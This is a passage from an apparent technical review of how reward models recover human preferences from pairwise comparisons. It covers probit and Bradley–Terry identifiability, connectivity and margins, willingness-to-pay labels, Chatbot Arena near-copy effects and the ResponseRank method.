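
Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 31% call it good, its mean and standard deviation are both about 0.67. If the shares for another response are 63% and 43%, its mean is the same but its standard deviation is 2, so people disagree about it much more.

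One anchor wouldn't be enough. It fixes the constant, but multiplying all standard deviations and all the means' distances from the threshold by the same factor still wouldn't change any answers. With two anchors, the anchor answers alone determine r and s, and comparisons only make the estimates more precise.

The method requires two extra judgments per response, and it assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good" and that the normal distribution is right. Existing preference datasets often lack these extra judgments, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of another reward model or of a language model acting as judge, setting the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. The anchors then fix the scale by that model's standards, which may differ from the annotators'.

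### The same comparisons from different populations

The formula for r and s assumes that whether a person likes one response is independent of whether they like another. In practice, tastes are correlated, and pairwise comparisons don't reveal this. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of which of several conflicting instructions a language model follows, gives an example with two possible distributions over a model's preference order. The same numbers can describe two populations of people. The table adds a third population with the same pairwise results.

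| Ranking, best first | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| **First choices for A, B, C** | **50%, 20%, 30%** | **20%, 50%, 30%** | **50%, 50%, 0** |

In all three populations, A beats B half the time, and A and B each beat C 70% of the time. But the most frequent first choice is A in population 1 and B in population 2, because the people who like C best rank B second in population 1 and A second in population 2. In population 3, nobody likes C best.

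From these three pairwise frequencies alone, a learner can infer only that between 20% and 50% of people like A best. Populations 1 and 2 lie at the two ends of this range. Bradley–Terry predicts that 41% will choose A, 41% B and 18% C. Laddha and colleagues show that the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss for the two populations is 35%, 35% and 30%, which is still wrong for both.

### Adding choices among three

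Asking people to choose the best of three would separate these populations. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that such choices are also enough to identify the full correlated probit model. In this model, the utilities of n items follow a joint normal distribution across people, with a mean for each item and a covariance for each pair, and each person picks the item with the highest utility. As before, each person's additive constant and the overall scale are free, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues normalise both.

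Even after this normalisation, infinitely many such models produce the same pairwise frequencies when there are three or more items. For example, if all means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. Suppose a train, a red bus and a blue bus have equal means, and each person values the two buses almost equally. The train wins half of its comparisons with each bus, as it would if tastes for all three were independent. But when all three are available, about half the people choose the train, compared with a third if tastes were independent.

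When the means differ, the pairwise frequency for items i and j depends only on the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of their utility difference. We can usually shift the means slightly and adjust the standard deviations so that every ratio stays the same. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion, because the normalised model has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairwise frequencies.

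With three items, there are four unknowns and three frequencies. Best-of-three choices add two independent numbers, since the three shares sum to 1. Together with the pairwise frequencies, these give the probability of each full ranking. For example, the probability of the ranking i, j, k is the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three. Best-of-three choices alone wouldn't be enough, because they provide only two numbers for four unknowns.

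The proof that the ranking probabilities identify the model is geometric. If we subtract the amount common to all three utilities, each person is a point in a plane. Three lines through the origin mark the ties between pairs of items and cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. We can stretch the plane until the normal distribution is equally wide in every direction, which changes the angles between the lines. Each pairwise frequency then gives the distance from the centre of the distribution to one line. With these distances fixed, the share of people in the wedge between two lines determines the angle between them. The distances and angles together determine how the plane was stretched, and therefore the means and covariances up to scale.

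With more than three items, the learner does this for every set of three. The sets {i, j, k} and {i, j, l} both include the utility difference between i and j, so the learner can put them on the same scale by making the variance of that difference equal in both. Repeating this puts all the sets on one scale.

It is harder to determine how many rankings are needed. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an efficient method that estimates every mean and covariance to within ε, using a number of three-way rankings that grows as n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. But their bound also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of any three items. Three items can be ranked in six ways, so γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The method may need far fewer rankings in practice, but the bound doesn't establish that.

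Their lower bound is more informative. If some pair of items appears in at most log(1/δ)/(4ε²) rankings, then the estimate is wrong by at least ε/4 with probability at least δ for one of two models whose covariances differ by at least ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, each pair must appear in about 300 rankings. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and each ranking covers three, so the learner needs at least about 490,000 rankings.

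Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by using a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others that person would prefer. In simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, the model was right 50% of the time when trained on pairs, the same as chance, and 79% of the time when trained on three-way choices.

On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the three-way data made the probit model up to five percentage points more accurate than pairs did. But a simple logit model, which ignores correlations, usually did just as well. The logit and three-way probit models had the same median accuracy in 14 of 16 tests, and the probit model's largest advantage was two points, on sushi. Correlations add little to these predictions because the average differences between items in these datasets are large.

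Correlations matter more when someone has to choose a set of items. For a menu with two kinds of sushi, the logit model picks fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The three-way probit model replaces one of them with sea urchin, which people either love or hate, and whose fans tend not to care for tuna. More people in the test data found their favourite on the probit model's menu.

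### One answer per person

Sometimes a developer can ask each person only one question, perhaps for privacy reasons. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what can be learned about a population from such answers. They assume that items have known positions, and that each person has an ideal point and always prefers the item closer to it.

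If the positions lie on a line, each question divides it at the midpoint between two items, and the answers show what share of people is on each side. If 30% are to the left of one midpoint and 80% are to the left of the next, 50% are between them. The learner can therefore find the share of people in every interval, although it knows almost nothing about any individual. With 1,000 people per question, the standard error of each share is at most about two percentage points.

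This assumption would also identify the population in the example of A, B and C. If the items lie on a line in that order, the pairwise frequencies fit only population 1. If the order is B, A, C, they fit only population 2. Knowing the positions can replace data on three-way choices here, as long as a single dimension describes people's tastes.

With two or more dimensions, the shares are generally no longer identifiable. Suppose one question asks about spicy or mild food, another asks about sweet or savoury, and each splits the population in half. Half the people might like spicy, sweet food and the rest mild, savoury food, or half might like spicy, savoury food and the rest mild, sweet food. Both populations would give the same answers, because nobody answered both questions. The number of regions also grows faster than the number of questions. Three lines in general position cut a plane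 into seven regions, but three questions provide only three frequencies.

Knowing that most regions are empty isn't enough either, since each population in the food example occupies only two of four regions. Tatli and colleagues give a sufficient condition that requires this kind of sparsity and also restricts which regions are occupied.

Without extra assumptions, the learner can still calculate limits on the share of people in each region. In the food example, the share who like spicy, sweet food is between 0 and 50%. A shorter version of the work, *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, gives these limits. It also proposes choosing the solution in which neighbouring regions have similar shares, adjusted for their size. This always produces a single answer, but it would spread people across all four food regions even if the population were sharply divided. For this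 reason, part of the error bound doesn't shrink however many people respond.

Asking each person both questions would resolve the food example, because the learner could count how many people give each combination of answers. The number of questions needed to locate each person in a region grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. The developer would also have to link each person's answers, and asking only one question may have been meant to avoid that.

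## What experiments and human data show

Most of the results so far assume something about the respondent that comparisons alone can't confirm. To check a recovered utility function, experimenters need to know the true one or have some other measure of it. They know the true one when they simulate a respondent with a utility function they wrote themselves.

### Simulations with a known utility

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study how well a learner that fits Bradley–Terry to one collection of pairs orders the pairs in another. In their theory, accuracy depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the size of the true utility gap in a test pair. If the gap is large, even a rough estimate has the right sign. The other is the connectivity degree, which measures how much the training pairs reveal about the test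 pairs:

λ = min E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

Here f and g are two utility functions in the hypothesis class, and Δf is the gap that f implies for a training pair. The numerator is the average squared difference between Δf and Δg over the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The minimum is attained by the two utilities that are hardest to distinguish using the training pairs, relative to how much the utilities differ on the test responses.

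If the training pairs come from the same distribution as the test pairs, λ is 2, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. Suppose instead that helpfulness and brevity vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 in the test responses, but every training pair has the difference vector (0.3, 0.2). If two candidates differ by t in the weight on helpfulness, their gaps differ by only 0.1t on the training pairs, while the variance in the denominator is t²/6, so λ is (0.1t)²/(t²/6) = 0.06. The average squared error in the gaps can then be up to 2/λ, or about 33, times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. With the difference vector (0.3, 0.3), all weights would imply the same gap, and λ would be zero. For linear utilities and for separate item scores, λ reduces to the eigenvalue conditions described earlier, but Pukdee and colleagues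 can also calculate it for neural networks.

The simulations use 16 items, each described by 128 random numbers. Every item serves as both a prompt and a possible response, and a two-layer neural network gives each response a true score between −1 and 1. The learner trains a network of the same shape on the simulated comparisons, so it can represent the true scoring function.

When Pukdee and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, at least 0.125 apart, the learner ordered more pairs correctly, especially when it had few comparisons. They also varied how the simulation drew the losing responses. Drawing mostly very good or mostly very bad ones lowered the connectivity degree. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, though high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

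### When no score function fits

Pukdee and colleagues also altered the simulated choice probabilities so that no score function could produce them, while keeping the best-fitting score function the same. A cycle of three items shows how this is possible. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and every pair comes up equally often. The best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if every pair split evenly. The predicted probability for every pair is therefore 50%, which is off by 10 percentage points however much data the learner has.

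The simulation gave the same kind of result. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when Bradley–Terry held and 0.066 when it didn't. The recovered scores were no further from their target when it didn't hold, with an error of 0.073, compared with 0.098 when it did. A learner can therefore find the best-fitting scores and still predict choices badly. The prediction error of 0.066 may fall further with more data, since it was 0.072 with a quarter as many comparisons.

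A perfect fit doesn't show that the scores are anyone's utility either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry holds exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Bradley–Terry therefore fits perfectly even if a developer labels a strong model's responses as winners and a weak model's as losers, without asking anyone which they prefer. A response that the strong model gives 3% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time would score log 3, about 1.1.

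### Four datasets and one test set

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. Each model was a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions and responses.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
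|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither margin nor connectivity alone explains the accuracies. SHP has the smallest margin but is more accurate than two datasets with larger margins, and it has the highest connectivity but only the second-highest accuracy. UltraFeedback does well on both measures. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which probably explains why they are less informative about general instructions.

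Four datasets are too few to test an explanation with two factors. HH-RLHF scores better than PKU-SafeRLHF on both measures but has slightly lower accuracy, though that difference is within the noise. The margins in the table come from the fitted reward models because the true margins are unknown. The correct answers for the test set came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

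Developers can't always increase margins and connectivity together. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if a developer draws N responses and pairs the best with one of the others, a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity.

### What held-out accuracy misses

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons set aside before training. These held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they leave out the same trade-offs. If the more detailed answer is always the longer one, the test can't show whether the model rewards detail or length. The guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove for Bradley–Terry covers only pairs compared in the data, even when the data are unlimited.

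Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between utilities, so a learner that returns (1, 9, 10) when the true utilities are (1, 2, 10) scores perfectly. Held-out likelihood, which uses the predicted probabilities, can reveal this error if the respondent makes mistakes, but only by assuming a link function.

*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes the Pearson distance correlation, which compares only the sizes of the utility gaps. It is the correlation, over random pairs, between the absolute true gap and the absolute estimated gap. For the three pairs of different items in the example, the true gaps are 1, 8 and 9, and the learner's are 8, 1 and 9. The correlation is −0.29, although the accuracy is 100%. Calculating it requires the true utilities, so it works in simulations but not on ordinary preference data. For real people, an experimenter needs a second kind of judgment that reflects how strong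 a preference is.

### Trade-offs across prompts

Suppose a developer has to choose between two language models that differ on only two prompts. One asks for the safe dose of a medicine, and the other for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the correct dose and model 2 a dangerous one, but model 2 writes the better poem, so each model wins one comparison. If the developer values the correct dose at 100 and the better poem at 1, model 1 is better by 99. A developer making greeting cards might value the correct dose at 1 and the better poem at 5, and so prefer model 2. Both developers would give the same answer to each comparison.

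In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this kind of example to prove that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from data that contain only the order of responses to each prompt. The proof is another two-hypothesis argument, in which the algorithm has to select the same model for both developers and that model is wrong for one of them.

The missing information is how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. The free constant for each prompt doesn't affect the comparison between the two models, because both answer the same prompts and adding a constant to the utility of every response to a prompt changes both totals equally.

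The theorem matters only if no available model is best on every prompt. If a third model gave the correct dose and also wrote the better poem, the order of the responses would be enough to choose it. To show that such trade-offs arise in training, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that training improves some answers at the expense of others, although overfitting could also explain some of the increases.

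Supporters of Bradley–Terry can reply that choice frequencies provide the missing information. If people pick the correct dose 95% of the time and the better poem 60% of the time, the log-odds are 2.9 and 0.4, so the learner would select model 1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the respondent always picks the better response.

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies can be a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, or correct medical advice over advice they know to be dangerous. The frequencies are about the same, but the second choice matters far more. This objection seems strong because it gives a concrete reason to doubt that one link function applies to all pairs.

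They also point out that most datasets contain only one answer per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. This second objection is weaker, because a reward model with shared features can pool answers about similar pairs.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers for over 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay. For each pair of responses, the labeller stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The labellers reported that this took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response.

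The values look sensible in the two examples the paper prints. A labeller gave a value of 6.34 when the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error code. The value was 0.13 when both responses adequately explained the term "nuclear family".

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model with DPO, which used only the order, and another with a variant that fits the model's implied reward gaps to the stated amounts. The second model's squared error in predicting the amounts on held-out pairs was 55.9% lower. Training on pure noise wouldn't have helped to predict new amounts, so the stated amounts contain some regularity that the order-only model doesn't capture.

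But this comparison favours the second model, because it was trained on the same kind of number that the test uses. A model trained to predict the length of the better response would also beat DPO at predicting length. So the test can't show that the amounts measure utility. Squared error also penalises a model whose gaps are all too large by the same factor, even though this scaling wouldn't change its choice between language models. A correlation would have avoided that problem.

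The stated amounts may be unreliable. Nobody had to pay, so labellers may have stated more than they would really spend. Exaggerating everything by the same factor would not change any trade-off, but they may have exaggerated more for safety than for style. The labellers also agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a separate set of examples. To make the amounts comparable across labellers, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation, which in effect assumes that all labellers care equally strongly on average.

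They also present the distribution of the amounts as evidence against Bradley–Terry, because it is more peaked than a logistic distribution and has thinner tails. This doesn't follow, because the distribution mixes two kinds of variation. Bradley–Terry restricts how the answers to one pair vary from one occasion to the next, but not how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

One of their experiments uses a fairer measure. Labellers saw two "models" that differed on three prompts, compared the responses to each prompt, and stated their willingness to pay. They then said which model they preferred as a whole. DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while the variant favours the one with the larger total willingness to pay. If a labeller would pay $5 for model 1's answer to one prompt and $1 for each of model 2's answers to the other two, DPO selects model 2 and the variant selects model 1.

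The variant selected a model that the labeller considered at least as good as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The labeller was indifferent in 12 of those, so both methods counted as right. In the other 36, the variant was right 32 times and DPO four times.

This is better evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs, because neither method was trained on the whole-model choices. It also shows that counting wins usually gives the same selection, at least with three prompts. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, since Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. Both kinds of judgment also came from the same labellers, who may have tried to be consistent.

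The evidence from full training runs is weaker. On held-out comparisons, the DPO model favoured the preferred response 51.1% of the time and the other model 51.6%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each comparison by willingness to pay, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%, a larger gap than plain accuracy showed. However, the plain accuracies are barely above chance, and with another training setting both models were right only 34% of the time.

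### One score for each chatbot

A large set of comparisons can also contradict itself, and this can be detected without any outside measure of utility. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, and a leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. These scores predict how often any model should beat any other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on 1.8 million votes about 129 models.

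Bakshi and colleagues expected the single score to fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter judges them on the few points where they differ, and the better version should win more often than the scores predict. The example of the train and two buses in the previous section rests on the same idea. Pairwise votes can't identify a separate correlation for every pair of models, so the researchers estimated one multiplier on the score gap for each kind of relationship, using relationships they had recorded before looking at the votes. The multiplier equals 1 for unrelated models.

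The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its direct contests with the smaller Llama 3 8B, excluding ties, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. A later release with 53 newer models and far fewer votes showed a similar pattern, but was too small to confirm each figure separately. The multiplier for versions drops to 1.21 if the analysis includes ties.

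Near-copies produce decisive results, but limited attention would predict less decisive votes if near-copies are hard to tell apart. We can't tell from the votes why the results are decisive. The points on which two versions differ may be easy to judge, or voters may disagree about qualities that both versions share.

The failure hardly affects the leaderboard. Correcting for it moved no model by more than three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. It matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because the uncorrected log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero on held-out votes.

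It is unclear whether reward models have the same problem. They often learn from comparisons between two responses by the same language model, which are about as closely related as responses can be. But a reward model scores a response to one prompt, while an Arena score averages over many prompts, and the averaging may cause part of the problem.

Bakshi and colleagues tested this by having language models choose among three answers. If each answer has a single score, the odds between two of them shouldn't depend on the third. When a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated third answer, the log-odds of choosing the uncopied answer over the copied one rose by 0.10 with all prompts pooled. Within individual prompts, the rise was only 0.03, which is compatible with zero.

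### Learning from signals of strength

Measuring willingness to pay requires an extra question, but a dataset may already contain some information about the strength of preferences. *ResponseRank* uses response times, agreement between annotators, or an annotator's statement that a preference is slight or clear. It assumes only that within some group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator, a stronger signal means a larger difference in utility.

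The method ranks the comparisons in each group by the signal and fits utilities to both that ranking and the choices. If s is the utility gap in favour of the chosen response, the probability that a comparison ranks next is its exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all comparisons not yet ranked. An artificial comparison with a gap of zero always ranks last, which pushes the other gaps above zero. With only one real comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1).

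Suppose an annotator answers one question quickly and another slowly. Under Bradley–Terry, utility gaps of 2 and 1 fit the two choices exactly as well as gaps of 1 and 2. *ResponseRank* gives the observed ranking a probability of 0.49 if the quick answer has the larger gap and 0.22 if it has the smaller one, so the response times are evidence that the quick answer has the larger gap.

In simulations with known utilities, the method matched Bradley–Terry trained on the full data while using 61 to 83% of the comparisons. It also recovered the sizes of utility gaps better, as measured by distance correlation. This held even though the simulated annotators worked at different speeds, because the method compared response times only within each annotator's answers.

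Results were weaker with real annotations. On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, response times didn't help, perhaps because they included time spent writing justifications. Using how strongly annotators said they preferred a response raised accuracy on the test set RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement between the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

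Agreement is a choice frequency based on four answers, so this last result somewhat supports the reply that frequencies carry information about strength. But RewardBench 2 tests which responses a reward model ranks highest. A gain on it doesn't show that the model learned how much better one response is than another, or that it would make the right trade-off between a medicine dose and a poem.
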